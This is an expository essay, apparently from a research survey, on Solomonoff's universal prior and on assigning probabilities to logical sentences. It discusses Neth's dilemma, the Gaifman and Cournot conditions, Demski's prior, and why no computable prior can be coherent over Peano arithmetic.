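The true source has to be in the mixture, which for a single fixed sequence means that some program must generate it. The full list of arithmetical truths does not meet this condition, since no program lists any completion of PA. Sterkenburg describes a weaker guarantee that needs no assumption about the source. On every sequence, the total log loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most a constant. M therefore does nearly as well as the best computable predictor, but if all computable predictors do badly on a sequence, M may do badly too.

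The bound also requires the bits to arrive in order and without gaps. The losses add up to −log M(x) because each prediction uses all the bits before it. The bound limits errors in predicting bit 1,000 from the first 999 bits, but does not cover predicting it from only the first ten. Mathematicians do not settle sentences in the order of a fixed list, so their evidence does not arrive in this form.

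### A machine that prefers a change of pattern

For any two universal machines U and V, the priors M_U and M_V agree within constant factors. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers therefore usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant and state only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Hutter considers an additive constant of 100 reasonable when comparing machines, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. But a multiplicative constant that does not affect a theorem about infinite sequences can still determine the next prediction.

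*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In a familiar programming language, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones forever". On another universal machine, the second program may be shorter. Suppose it takes 5 bits there and the first takes 25. After ten zeros, the weights of these two programs favour a one as the next digit by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one.

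The example is a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, which *Gruesome predictions* (Neth 2026) works out with two emeralds, each green or blue. If we give equal probability to there being zero, one or two green emeralds, and divide the middle case equally between its two orders, then seeing that the first emerald is green raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3. An emerald is grue if it is the first one and green, or the second one and blue. If we instead give equal probability to zero, one or two grue emeralds, and again divide the middle case equally, seeing that the first is green lowers the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 1/3. Each prior is even over its own categories, but additional assumptions about how someone sampled the emeralds can favour the first prior.

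The usual reply is that the differences disappear with more data. In the example with ten zeros, an eleventh zero rules out the 5-bit program. Other short programs may predict a later change, but the 25-bit program for endless zeros limits the total loss to 25 bits. More generally, any two universal priors dominate each other, so after rescaling they give probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictions of two such priors almost surely converge.

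This reply barely addresses the short run. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix a sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the ratio between the probabilities they assign it can be anything. So a reasoner with little evidence still needs another reason to prefer one machine.

### Putnam's diagonal sequence

The other standard objection is that M is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute M's predictions to any accuracy. We could then build a sequence one bit at a time, by computing the probabilities of 0 and 1 to within 0.01 and choosing the bit with the lower estimate. The true probabilities add up to at most 1, so each chosen bit has probability at most 0.51 and adds at least 0.97 bits to the loss, which therefore grows without limit. But a program generates this sequence, so the total loss can never exceed the length of that program, which is a contradiction.

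Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to design a universal inductive logic. The argument works against any computable prior. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the general result that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.

Defenders of M reply that we can use computable approximations, for example by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps, or by giving less weight to slow programs, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does. In 1997 Solomonoff described algorithmic probability as a kind of "gold standard" for induction, which practical methods could approach with more computing power.

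### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the replies to the two objections undermine each other. The first reply relies on convergence, which M has because it gives positive probability to every computable sequence. The second replaces M with a computable probability measure p. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence D on which p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so p gives D probability zero. A different approximation q may give D positive probability, and then the convergence theorem does not apply to p and q.

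Two priors can continue to disagree even when they are updated on the same evidence. Let p treat every bit as a fair coin flip, and let q give half its weight to the same fair coin and half to an endless sequence of zeros. After ten zeros, p gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, whereas q gives it about 0.9995. If the zeros continue, p's probability stays at 1/2 while q's approaches 1. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under another, then the first also gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

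If we accepted only approximations that give probability zero to the same events, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences before seeing any data. M was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption.

Neth also considers a defender who says that M is their real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting it. He grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that any physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems plausible that physical reasoners can represent and act on only computable priors.

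Sterkenburg endorses the dilemma and adds that "approximation" is too loose a term. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and finite search limits that make the predictor count as an approximation to M. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable method unless we also have grounds for choosing a machine and a method of approximation.

Despite the dilemma, a mixture over a computable list of computable measures keeps a limited guarantee, because the dominance argument still works for each measure on the list. If the true source has weight 2^−100, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most 100 bits. By Putnam's argument, however, any such list omits some computable sources. If the true source is one of them, the predictions may stay wrong however much data we collect.

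## Why weight sentences and theories by their length?

The universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter codes. In logic, we can similarly give a sentence of n bits a weight near 2^−n, or a theory of complexity K a weight near 2^−K. Hutter derives such weights from two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, so every hypothesis gets some weight. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation, so simpler hypotheses get more. The maxims leave open whether the weights must depend on length, and weights that ignore length can serve some of the same purposes.

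### Infinitely many sentences

No probability distribution can make all sentences equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability 0, the total would be 0. At most 1,000 sentences can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so every sentence beyond some length must have a lower probability than that. The same argument works for any other positive threshold. In this weak sense, all distributions over sentences favour short ones, although a distribution may still give a particular million-symbol sentence more weight than any short sentence.

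When a sentence is built at random symbol by symbol, its probability falls steadily with length, because every further symbol multiplies the probability by a factor below 1. Demski uses a grammar that picks each element of a sentence with a fixed probability. Variables are numbered, and each step in writing a number is a choice among the ten digits and a stop symbol, each with probability 1/11. The number 7 takes two choices and has probability 1/121, while 123 takes four and has probability 1/14,641.

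Uniform distributions exist over some other infinite sets, but they can make learning impossible. In *How to confirm “all ravens are black”?*, Li gives equal weight to every way of assigning each individual to one of several kinds. With four kinds (raven or not, black or not), the next individual has a 1/4 probability of being a black raven, whatever kinds the previous individuals were.

### Sentences with probability zero

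A sentence that starts at probability 0 stays there, whatever evidence we condition on. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* connects this with Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. So any sentence that might be true needs a positive prior probability. Gaifman and Snir called priors that meet this requirement non-dogmatic.

Weighting sentences by length is one way to give every sentence that the axioms don't refute a probability above zero. We draw a sentence S with probability 2^−(length of S), adopt it unless the axioms refute it, and then extend the result to a completion. Each unrefuted sentence then has a probability at least equal to its weight. If a 50-bit sentence starts at 2^−50, evidence that favours it by 2^50 to 1, such as correctly predicting 50 fair coin flips, brings it to about even odds. But any other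 positive weights would also keep every unrefuted sentence above zero.

### A hundred black ravens

General laws can have probability zero even under a prior that seems to favor no hypothesis. In Hutter's example, we draw ravens from an infinite population and treat every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n + 1). After 100 black ravens, the next one is black with probability 101/102, or about 0.99, and the chance that at least 99% of ravens are black is about 0.64. The chance that the next 100 are all black is about 0.5, and for the next 10,000 it is about 0.01. The chance that all the remaining ravens are black is 0, however many black ravens we have seen.

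This is because the first non-black raven is number k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first raven and 1/6 for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 over all k, so the probability that no exception ever comes is 0. Assuming a finite population raises that probability only slightly. If there are a million ravens and the first 100 are black, the probability that all are black is still only about 0.0001.

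Suppose instead that we give "all ravens are black" a prior mass of 0.1 and spread the other 0.9 evenly over the proportions. The chance that 100 observed ravens are all black is 1 if the law holds and 1/101 under the even spread. Observing them therefore raises the odds for the law from 1:9 to 101:9, a probability of about 0.92. A single white raven would refute the law and return us to the predictions of the even spread.

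The size of the mass also matters, because the law's odds against this rival grow only in proportion to the number of ravens. A law that starts with a mass of 2^−50 needs about 10^15 black ravens to reach even odds. Hutter says that other special proportions, such as 0, 1/2 and 1/6, should also get positive mass, since they may appear in hypotheses such as "the die is fair". He ends by giving every computable proportion a mass of 2^−K.

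Li finds the same fault in a family of rules due to Carnap. Under these rules, the next individual is of a certain kind with probability (m + λγ)/(n + λ), where m of the n individuals so far were of that kind, γ is the initial probability, and λ controls how slowly the probability moves away from γ. For every positive λ, "all ravens are black" has probability 0, because the chance that the next raven is an exception falls only about as fast as 1/n, and these chances sum to infinity. Solomonoff's prior avoids this because some program generates a world in which every raven is black, and that program keeps its positive weight however many black ravens we observe.

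Li also repairs Carnap's rule without using programs, by replacing the counts with their squares. The chance of an exception then falls like 1/n², so the sum of these chances is finite. With two colours, equal initial probabilities and λ = 2, "all are black" has a prior probability of about 0.19. So a prior can give a law positive probability without measuring its complexity.

### The Gaifman and Cournot conditions

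*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, by Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, treats all general laws at once, again without using length. It relies on two conditions. The Gaifman condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964, ties a law to its instances:

P(for all x, F(x)) = the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n)) as n grows.

Coherence only guarantees that the left side is no greater than the right. The two can differ because some structures contain things that no expression in the language names. For example, a structure might contain the ordinary numbers and some extra ones that no numeral names, and F might hold of everything except one of the extra numbers. A prior with all its weight on this structure gives every instance F(n) probability 1 and the law probability 0. The Gaifman condition amounts to putting all the weight on what the paper calls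 separating structures, in which every false law has a counterexample with a name in the language.

The Cournot condition requires that anything possible have positive probability. Its strong form applies to every sentence that is true in some structure, which makes it the same as non-dogmatism. Its weaker form applies only to sentences that are true in some separating structure.

The strong form conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Consider a language with a single name, a, and the sentence "a has property p, and something does not". The sentence is true in some structures, so the strong form requires it to have positive probability. But the only instance we can name is "a has p and a does not have p", which has probability 0, so the Gaifman condition requires the sentence to have probability 0. The same conflict arises in arithmetic with "PA is inconsistent", which means that some number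 encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If PA is consistent, it does not refute this sentence, so a non-dogmatic prior gives the sentence a positive probability. But PA proves, for each particular number, that the number does not encode such a proof, so under the Gaifman condition a prior that accepts PA must give the sentence probability 0.

The weaker pair of conditions is exactly what learning general laws requires. A law implies all its instances, so

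P(law, given the first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

This tends to 1 only if P(law) is positive and the denominator falls to P(law). If the law has probability 0.1 but the probability of the instances levels off at 0.4, confidence in the law never rises above 0.25. The paper proves that a prior can confirm every law that holds in some separating structure if and only if it meets the Gaifman condition and the weaker Cournot condition.

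A short construction shows that such priors exist. List all the sentences that are true in some separating structure, and choose one such structure for each. Give the structure chosen for the i-th sentence weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true. Each listed sentence has positive probability because it is true in the structure chosen for it. The Gaifman condition holds because every chosen structure is separating.

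This construction does not depend on length, since the list can be in any order. If we list sentences from shortest to longest, a sentence of n bits comes no later than about position 2^(n+1), so its weight is at least about 2^−(2n+2). This also weights sentences by length, but the weight falls faster than 2^−n. We could not carry out the construction in practice, because no program can decide which sentences are true in at least one structure.

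### What the Gaifman condition costs in arithmetic

The Gaifman condition helps us learn about ravens, but it leaves nothing to learn about numbers. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that any coherent prior that meets the condition and gives PA probability 1 also gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

The proof adds one quantifier at a time. PA settles whether any given even number is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every finite conjunction of its instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. If it is false, PA refutes one of the instances, and the conjecture has probability 0. Checking more even numbers could therefore never change a reasoner's confidence in the conjecture. The twin prime conjecture takes one more step. For each x, the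 claim that a larger pair of twin primes exists already has probability 0 or 1, and taking the limit over x gives the conjecture a probability of 0 or 1. The same step works for any number of quantifiers.

Such a prior is also much further from being computable than Kolmogorov complexity. A program can produce estimates that converge to K(x). Other quantities defined by formulas of arithmetic may need nested limits, but only finitely many. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so no finite number of nested limits can compute this prior.

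Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem. Their language adds empirical terms, such as "black", to arithmetic. They called a prior definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences such as "raven 50 is black". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language, since the definable part of the prior then covers hardly any of it.

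Mercier and colleagues drop the Gaifman condition instead. To build a completion of PA, we go through all sentences in order and add each one unless PA and the earlier additions refute it, in which case we add its negation. The result is approximable, because we can add a sentence provisionally and revise the list if a refutation turns up. They then average finitely many such completions, each starting from different empirical assumptions, so that some probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

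An average of finitely many completions still gives probability 0 to many sentences that PA does not refute. We can fix this by using infinitely many completions, weighted by sentence length. For each sentence S, we build a completion that starts from S if PA does not refute it, and weight that completion by the length of S. The weighted average is approximable, coherent and non-dogmatic.

No coherent prior that gives PA probability 1 is computable. Suppose a program could compute such a prior P to any accuracy. We could then go through the sentences in order, adding either S or not S to our earlier choices for each sentence S. To choose, we would estimate the probability of each option together with the earlier choices until one estimate was clearly above 0, and pick that option. Anything that contradicts PA has probability 0, so our choices would be consistent with PA and with each other.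 The program would therefore list a completion of PA, which is impossible. Nor can a program approximate every probability from below, because a lower bound on P(not S) gives an upper bound on P(S), which would let us compute P to any accuracy.

Mercier and colleagues doubt that an approximable prior is very useful to finite reasoners. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they can usually say how fast their estimates improve with more data, whereas an approximable prior comes with no such rate.

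### Is the preference for short sentences only bookkeeping?

A sceptic could accept these results and still regard the preference for short sentences as merely a device to keep infinite sums finite. A reasoner with limited memory considers only finitely many sentences, so it could weight them equally. The sceptic would rather learn from experience whether the world is simple than assume that it is.

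Demski offers his prior partly as a theory of universal learning through logical theories, and equal weights don't suit that purpose. Suppose there are a million ravens, and we consider the hypothesis that all are black along with a million rivals of the form "the first non-black raven is number k". Observing 100 black ravens rules out 100 rivals, but if all the hypotheses started with equal weight, "all are black" still has a probability of about one in a million. It would remain improbable until we had seen nearly every raven. "All are black" and "the first non-black raven is number 500,000" fit the first 499,999 observations equally well, so until we see raven 500,000, only the prior can favour one of them.

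With length weights, each rival's weight is halved for every bit needed to state k. If we use the self-delimiting code for numbers from earlier, the probability of "all are black" starts at about 0.94 and rises to 0.995 after 100 black ravens. The sceptic can fairly reply that most of this confidence came from the weights, before anyone saw a raven. Learning from a small sample requires some unequal weighting, but that does not show that length is the right basis for it.

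The case for length is weaker still when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose a trustworthy source tells us that a complicated sum equals exactly one of three expressions, which are 10, 20 and 30 bits long. Weights of 2^−length give the shortest a probability of 0.999, weights of 1/length give it 0.55, and equal weights give it 0.33. With only three expressions, the total weight is finite under all three schemes, so the requirement of a finite sum does not favour any of them.

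Length weights give an answer about the digits of π that few people would accept. Consider the hundred digits starting at the 10^100th, and suppose the shortest description we can find is 30 bits for a hundred zeros and 350 bits for almost any other string. There are 10^100 possible strings, so weights of 2^−length give a hundred zeros a probability of about 1 in 4,700, whereas treating all digits as equally likely gives 1 in 10^100.

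Kolmogorov complexity itself would not mislead us in quite this way, because the correct string also has a short program. But a reasoner who cannot run that program cannot tell which of the messy-looking strings is the simple one. A number can also have a short program without simple patterns being especially common among its digits. One example is 0.123456789101112..., in which every string of a given length appears equally often in the long run.

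### Short sentences and short theories

Preferring short sentences does not mean that they are more likely to be true. Every sentence has a negation of almost the same length, and their probabilities add up to 1, so long sentences cannot all be improbable. Lengthening a sentence can lower or raise its probability. For example, "A and B" and "A or B" are both longer than A, but the first is at most as probable as A and the second is at least as probable.

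As another example, the probability that a random arithmetical expression equals 42 does not fall to zero as the expression gets longer, because a fixed share of long expressions have the form "42 + 0 × (something long)".

In Demski's prior, shorter sentences are more likely to be drawn as axioms, so short finite theories are more likely than long ones. Whatever follows from a theory is at least as probable as the theory itself. A theorem a million symbols long can therefore be highly probable if it follows from a few short, highly probable axioms.

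Weighting theories by length also differs from weighting sentences by length when a theory has infinitely many axioms. PA has low complexity, but no consistent finite set of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies all its induction axioms, so if we draw such sentences one at a time, we have to draw infinitely many of the right ones to get PA. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a modification of Demski's prior that instead draws programs, each of which may print an infinite list of sentences. A single short program prints all the axioms of PA, so PA can have positive probability.

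This version resembles Solomonoff's prior more closely because it weights theories by the programs that generate them. But *a problem with the modified demski prior* argues that this prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction on empirical problems, though the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap.

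## Can the universal prior be placed directly on a list of truth values?

A completion of PA is an infinite sequence of bits, where bit n again gives the truth value of sentence n. M is already a prior on such sequences, so we might not need a special prior for logic. Demski considers this idea before building his own prior. We condition M on the bits of the sentences we have accepted, and the probability of any other sentence is the conditional probability that its bit is 1.

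The accepted sentences are scattered through the list, but M assigns probabilities to initial stretches. To find the probability that bit 7 is 1, we add up M(x) over the 64 seven-bit strings that end in 1. If we extend those strings to eight bits, the sum gets smaller, because some programs output only seven bits. We therefore use the rescaled version of M.

### Demski's two objections

The definition of M doesn't depend on what the bits stand for. Every finite string is printed by some program, so M gives each one positive probability, including those that break the laws of logic. Suppose bits 5, 9 and 20 stand for A, B and "A implies B". If we condition on bits 5 and 20 being 1, B should have probability 1, but M still gives some probability to strings with a 0 at bit 9. The negation of A also keeps some probability, even though we have conditioned on A.

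Demski's other objection is about order. A program can list everything that follows from the accepted sentences, but it lists the consequences in the order its proof search finds them, not in numerical order. M is a mixture of programs that print their bits from left to right, so each program has to print bit 39 before bit 40. If PA leaves sentence 39 undecided, a program that waits for a proof or a refutation will wait forever. It could print a guess instead, but the guess might contradict a proof that it would have found later.

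### Programs that fill in the list out of order

To deal with the ordering problem, Demski lets programs print pairs, each made up of a location and a bit. The pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1, whether or not the program has printed anything for bit 39. A proof search can now fill in the list as it goes, by printing (n, 1) when it proves sentence n and (n, 0) when it refutes it. But a program might also print (40, 1) and later (40, 0). Demski defines three priors that treat such conflicts differently:

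- M′1 uses the earliest pair for each location.
- M′2 throws a program out as soon as it prints conflicting pairs, and the program then contributes nothing.
- M′3 uses the latest pair for each location. A program that keeps reversing a bit forever contributes nothing to that bit.

M′1 dominates M because a program that prints from left to right is a special case of one that prints pairs. M′2 dominates M′1 because under M′2 we can imitate any M′1 program by adding a filter that blocks a second pair for the same location. M′3 dominates M′2 because under M′3 we can imitate throwing a program out by making it print conflicting pairs for every location forever. Demski conjectures that none of these relations holds in reverse.

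The more permissive priors are harder to compute. A program can approximate M′1 from below, because the earliest pair for a location never changes once it appears. Under M′2, an estimate can also fall when a program contradicts itself, but this happens at most once per program and the estimates still converge. M′3 is not approximable, a result Demski takes from Schmidhuber's work on generalised Kolmogorov complexity.

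Printing in pairs does not enforce the laws of logic. A program that prints (5, 1), (20, 1) and (9, 0) makes A and "A implies B" true and B false, but all three priors accept it because it never gives one location two values. Demski therefore regards them as alternative priors for predicting sequences, not as priors over theories. M′2 comes closest to a prior over theories, because a program that derives consequences from inconsistent axioms eventually prints a conflicting pair. Demski conjectures that, for predicting sequences, M′2 is equivalent to his random-theory prior up to constant factors and powers.

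### A proposal to use M anyway

In the LessWrong post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) doubted that Demski's objections were real problems. cousin_it proposed searching through all proofs in PA in order of increasing length and conditioning M on each result, setting bit n to 1 when the search finds a proof of sentence n and to 0 when it finds a refutation. Every theorem then reaches probability 1 by the time its proof is found.

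The hope was that M would give most theorems a probability close to 1 long before that, because it would learn every computable regularity in the data. If all the sentences of some easily recognised kind were theorems, M would soon give high probability to the rest of that kind, including those with proofs far too long to find. It would also learn that B is a theorem whenever A and "A implies B" are. M could then learn logic from the list instead of having it built in.

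In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof that M learns such regularities. She pointed out that the known result, in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), is much narrower. If a computable rule always correctly predicts some bits of a sequence and makes no prediction about the others, the probability that the rescaled M assigns to the predicted bits tends to 1, even if the other bits follow no pattern. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the same holds for rules that fix only the probabilities of certain bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves this for a variant of M whose programs can query an oracle about each other's output probabilities.

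The 2011 theorem covers only the prediction of a bit from all the bits before it. Kosoy noted that nobody had proved that M gives two future bits the same probability in advance if some regularity makes them equal. Rules of inference cause the same difficulty. If we list sentences by length, "A implies B" comes after both A and B, so the theorem applies to predicting the bit of "A implies B" from the bits of A and B. A mathematician who has proved A and "A implies B" needs to infer B, which comes earlier in the list.

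### A true law that never gains probability

cousin_it retracted the proposal and supplied a counterexample to the reasoning behind it. Take a prior that is an equal mixture of two hypotheses. Under hypothesis E, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin flips. Under hypothesis O, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are coin flips. Now suppose that every bit of the actual sequence is 0.

A zero at an odd position halves the weight of E relative to O, and a zero at an even position reverses this. The probability of E is therefore 1/3 after every odd number of bits and 1/2 after every even number. The law "all even bits are 0" is true, but its probability starts at 1/2 and never rises above that.

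If we saw only the even bits, each zero would double the odds for E and its probability would tend to 1, but the odd bits cancel this gain. Bayesian updating leads to the truth about such laws with probability 1 under the prior, but this prior gives the row of zeros probability 0.

M gives the row of zeros a positive probability, so this sequence causes no trouble. cousin_it expected M to avoid such failures in general but could not prove it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, have since proved that a related failure occurs on some sequence with a 0 at every even position. On this sequence, M's probability of a 1 at the next even position tends to 0, but so slowly that these probabilities add up to infinity. The product of M's probabilities for a 0 at each later even position, given the odd bits as they arrive, is therefore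 0 however late we start. In this sense, M gives probability 0 to the law that all later even bits are 0, even though its predictions for the next even bit become almost certain.

Every computable measure gives the set of such sequences probability 0, so a sequence from a computable source is almost surely not one of them. But the set of completions of PA also has probability 0 under every computable measure, for reasons given below, so we cannot dismiss the exceptional sequences on this ground when the data are truth values.

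### Wei Dai's proof-searching program

In another comment, Wei Dai raised a difficulty that would remain even if M learned every regularity. A short program can search all proofs in PA up to a length of, say, 10^100 and then print the whole row, with 1 for each sentence it has proved, 0 for each it has refuted, and a random bit for each of the rest. This program is right about every sentence that anyone will ever prove or refute in practice.

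Suppose the search program is 10,000 bits longer than a program that prints a coin flip for every sentence. Each proof or refutation we find halves the weight of the coin-flipping program relative to the search program. After 10,020 of them, the search program outweighs the coin-flipping program by about a million to one. Wei Dai found it hard to think of equally short programs that would do as well, apart from searches with a different limit. Conditioning on proofs would therefore put almost all of M's weight on brute-force searches.

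The resulting probabilities do not help a reasoner with limited time. If a sentence has a proof within the limit, its probability is close to 1, but we would have to carry out the search to know this. If it has neither a proof nor a refutation within the limit, its probability is about 1/2. Suppose this is true of all ten claims "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 0", "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 1" and so on. Each then gets probability 1/2, independently of the others. The probability that exactly one of them is true is therefore 10/1,024, or about 1%, although PA proves that exactly one is true.

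A search program that chose the digit uniformly at random would give more sensible answers. But it would fit the proofs found so far no better than the cruder program, so conditioning on those proofs would never favour it.

cousin_it replied that the slowness of these programs was a separate issue, which a prior that favours fast programs, such as the speed prior, might resolve.

### Sorting theorems from refutable sentences

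The difficulties so far concern M, and a different prior on rows of bits might avoid them. But the last section showed that no computable prior can be coherent and give PA probability 1. A more direct proof shows that computable assignments fail even when we require much less than full coherence.

Suppose a program D answers 1 or 0 for every sentence, with 1 for every theorem of PA and 0 for every sentence PA refutes. It can give either answer for undecided sentences. The recursion theorem lets us write programs that refer to their own text, so we can write a program Q that constructs the sentence R, "Q stops and outputs 1", runs D on R, and outputs the opposite of D's answer.

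If D answers 1, then Q outputs 0. PA can verify this run step by step, so PA refutes R, and D should have answered 0. If D answers 0, then Q outputs 1, PA proves R, and D should have answered 1. Either way D is wrong about R, so no such program exists.

A program can list the theorems or the refutable sentences, but no program can sort all sentences into two groups with the theorems in one and the refutable sentences in the other. Logicians therefore call the two sets recursively inseparable. Levin's *Forbidden Information* treats a closely related fact about programs as the mathematical essence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

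Suppose we could compute, to any accuracy, an assignment that gives every theorem a probability of at least 0.6 and every refutable sentence a probability of at most 0.4. We could then estimate each sentence's probability to within 0.05 and answer 1 if the estimate was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This would be the program D, which cannot exist. Every computable assignment must therefore give some theorem less than 0.6 or some refutable sentence more than 0.4. The same argument works for 0.51 and 0.49. Coherence over PA requires 1 and 0, so no computable assignment is coherent over PA.

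### Coin flips can complete some theories

In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a randomised program prints one particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then an ordinary program can print it too. This doesn't settle whether a randomised program could print a completion of PA, because PA has uncountably many completions. Each could have probability 0 while all of them together had a positive probability.

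Levin points out that this happens for some artificial theories, which no program can complete but which random choices complete with probability 99%. We can build one whose basic statements are "bit 1 is 1", "bit 2 is 1" and so on, about an unspecified infinite sequence. For each string x with K(x) ≤ (length of x) − 7, we add the axiom that the sequence does not begin with x. A program can list these axioms by looking for short programs.

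The complexity of a computable sequence's first n bits grows only about as fast as log n, so no computable sequence satisfies all of the axioms. But by the Kraft inequality, the chance that a series of coin flips violates any axiom is at most 2^−7, so coin flips complete this theory more than 99% of the time.

PA is different, because a randomised program prints a completion of it with probability 0, as Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, call a set of sequences negligible if no randomised program prints a member of it with positive probability. Some sequences of coin flips contain enough information to compute a completion of PA. But Frank Stephan showed that if such a sequence also passes the standard tests of randomness, it can be used to work out which programs stop. The sequences that can be used this way have total probability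 0.

M is the output distribution of a universal machine that runs on coin flips, so it too gives the completions of PA a total weight of 0. We therefore can't add logic to M simply by conditioning it on the row being a completion of PA, because that would mean dividing by zero. We can still condition on the first n bits being consistent with PA, for any n, but the resulting probabilities are not guaranteed to converge as n grows.

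M also dominates every computable measure, so no computable measure can put positive weight on the completions of PA. A coherent assignment that accepts PA puts all of its weight on these completions, so it cannot be computable.

### Getting the first n bits right

We might ask for only the beginning of a completion instead of the whole. A string of n bits begins some completion exactly when PA does not refute the combination of sentences and negations that it describes. Bienvenu and Porter show that M's total weight on these strings falls to 0 as n grows, and that for every k we can compute a length n at which the total is at most 2^−k. They call sets of sequences with this property deep, and credit the result for PA to Levin and Stephan, whose papers contain it implicitly.

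The proof replaces the list of sentences with a table that has an entry for each program and input. If the program outputs 0 or 1 on that input, the entry must be that output. If the program never stops, the entry can be either bit. Any completion of PA gives a correct table, because we can fill each entry by looking up the truth value of "this program outputs 1 on this input" in the completion. PA proves that sentence if the output is 1 and refutes it if the output is 0. So if correct tables are hard to produce, completions are too.

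We now write a program that makes as many tables wrong as it can. By the recursion theorem, it can find the entries that belong to itself, and its own outputs determine what those entries must be. For each k, it takes a block of the table that contains 2^(k+1) of its own entries and leaves them all open at first. It then repeats two steps:

- It approximates M from below and waits until the tables that are still correct on this block have a total weight of at least 2^−k.
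- It picks one of its open entries, finds which bit the greater weight of those tables has there, and outputs the opposite bit.

When k = 10, each repetition makes tables with a total weight of at least 1/2,048 wrong. All the weights add up to at most 1, so this can happen at most 2,048 times. The block contains 2,048 of the program's own entries, so the program never runs out of them, and eventually the weight of the correct tables stays below 1/1,024. We can compute in advance the length at which the block ends.

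Like Putnam's diagonal sequence, this construction repeatedly picks the less expected bit. Putnam's argument needs a computable predictor, but this construction works against M itself because the program can decide when to act using only estimates of M from below.

The chance that a randomised program fills in a whole table correctly falls quite slowly as the table grows. According to Levin, if the table has an entry for every n-bit input, this chance is at most about 2^−n, up to a constant and a slowly growing factor. Such a table has N = 2^n entries, so the bound is about 1/N. This is far higher than 2^−N, the chance of getting every entry right by flipping coins when each entry has a fixed value.

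A strategy of Levin's does nearly as well as this bound allows. Suppose we want the first 1,000 bits of a completion. The number of 1,000-bit strings that begin a completion is more than 2^(g−1) and at most 2^g for some whole number g between 0 and 1,000. We guess g at random, discard strings as we refute them until at most 2^g are left, and pick one of those at random. The guess is right with probability 1/1,001, and in that case more than half of the remaining strings begin a completion, so the strategy succeeds with probability at least 1/2,002.

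The falling probability also confirms part of Demski's conjecture about M′1. The relevant event is that every sentence PA decides among the first n has the right bit. For every n, a proof search that prints pairs eventually gets all of these bits right. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, M′1 gives the event a probability of at least 2^−10,000 for every n. Under M, the event's probability tends to 0 as n grows, because the proof above needs only the bits of sentences that PA decides. M therefore does not dominate M′1.

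### Information about the halting problem

None of this excludes methods that are neither programs nor coin flips. Gödel suggested in 1961 that mathematicians might go on recognising new axioms as evident, in a way that no machine could imitate, and settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question. Levin's paper is a reply to this hope, and it relies on a measure of how much two objects have in common. The mutual information of two strings is

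I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. This is the number of bits we save by describing the strings together. If x is a million coin flips and y is x with every bit reversed, we save about a million bits. If y is a separate series of a million flips, we almost always save only the few bits that state their common length.

For infinite sequences, we can't simply compare beginnings of equal length. As Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, points out, even two rows of zeros would then have infinite mutual information, because each beginning reveals its own length. Levin's definition charges for extracting strings from the sequences:

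I(α : β) = log of the sum, over all strings x and y, of 2^(I(x : y) − K(x given α) − K(y given β)).

Mutual information defined in this way obeys conservation laws. If a program A turns α into another infinite sequence, the new sequence has at most K(A) plus a constant more bits of information about β than α has. Adding random bits can also increase the information, but the chance of gaining k bits is at most about 2^−k. Levin stated these laws in 1974, and Vereshchagin published the first proof of the one about randomness.

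Ω is the probability that the universal machine U stops when coin flips supply its program. The first n bits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits stop. To find these programs, we run all programs in parallel until those that have stopped have a total probability at least as large as the number given by the n bits. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running then will never stop, because stopping would add at least 2^−n to the total and push it above Ω.

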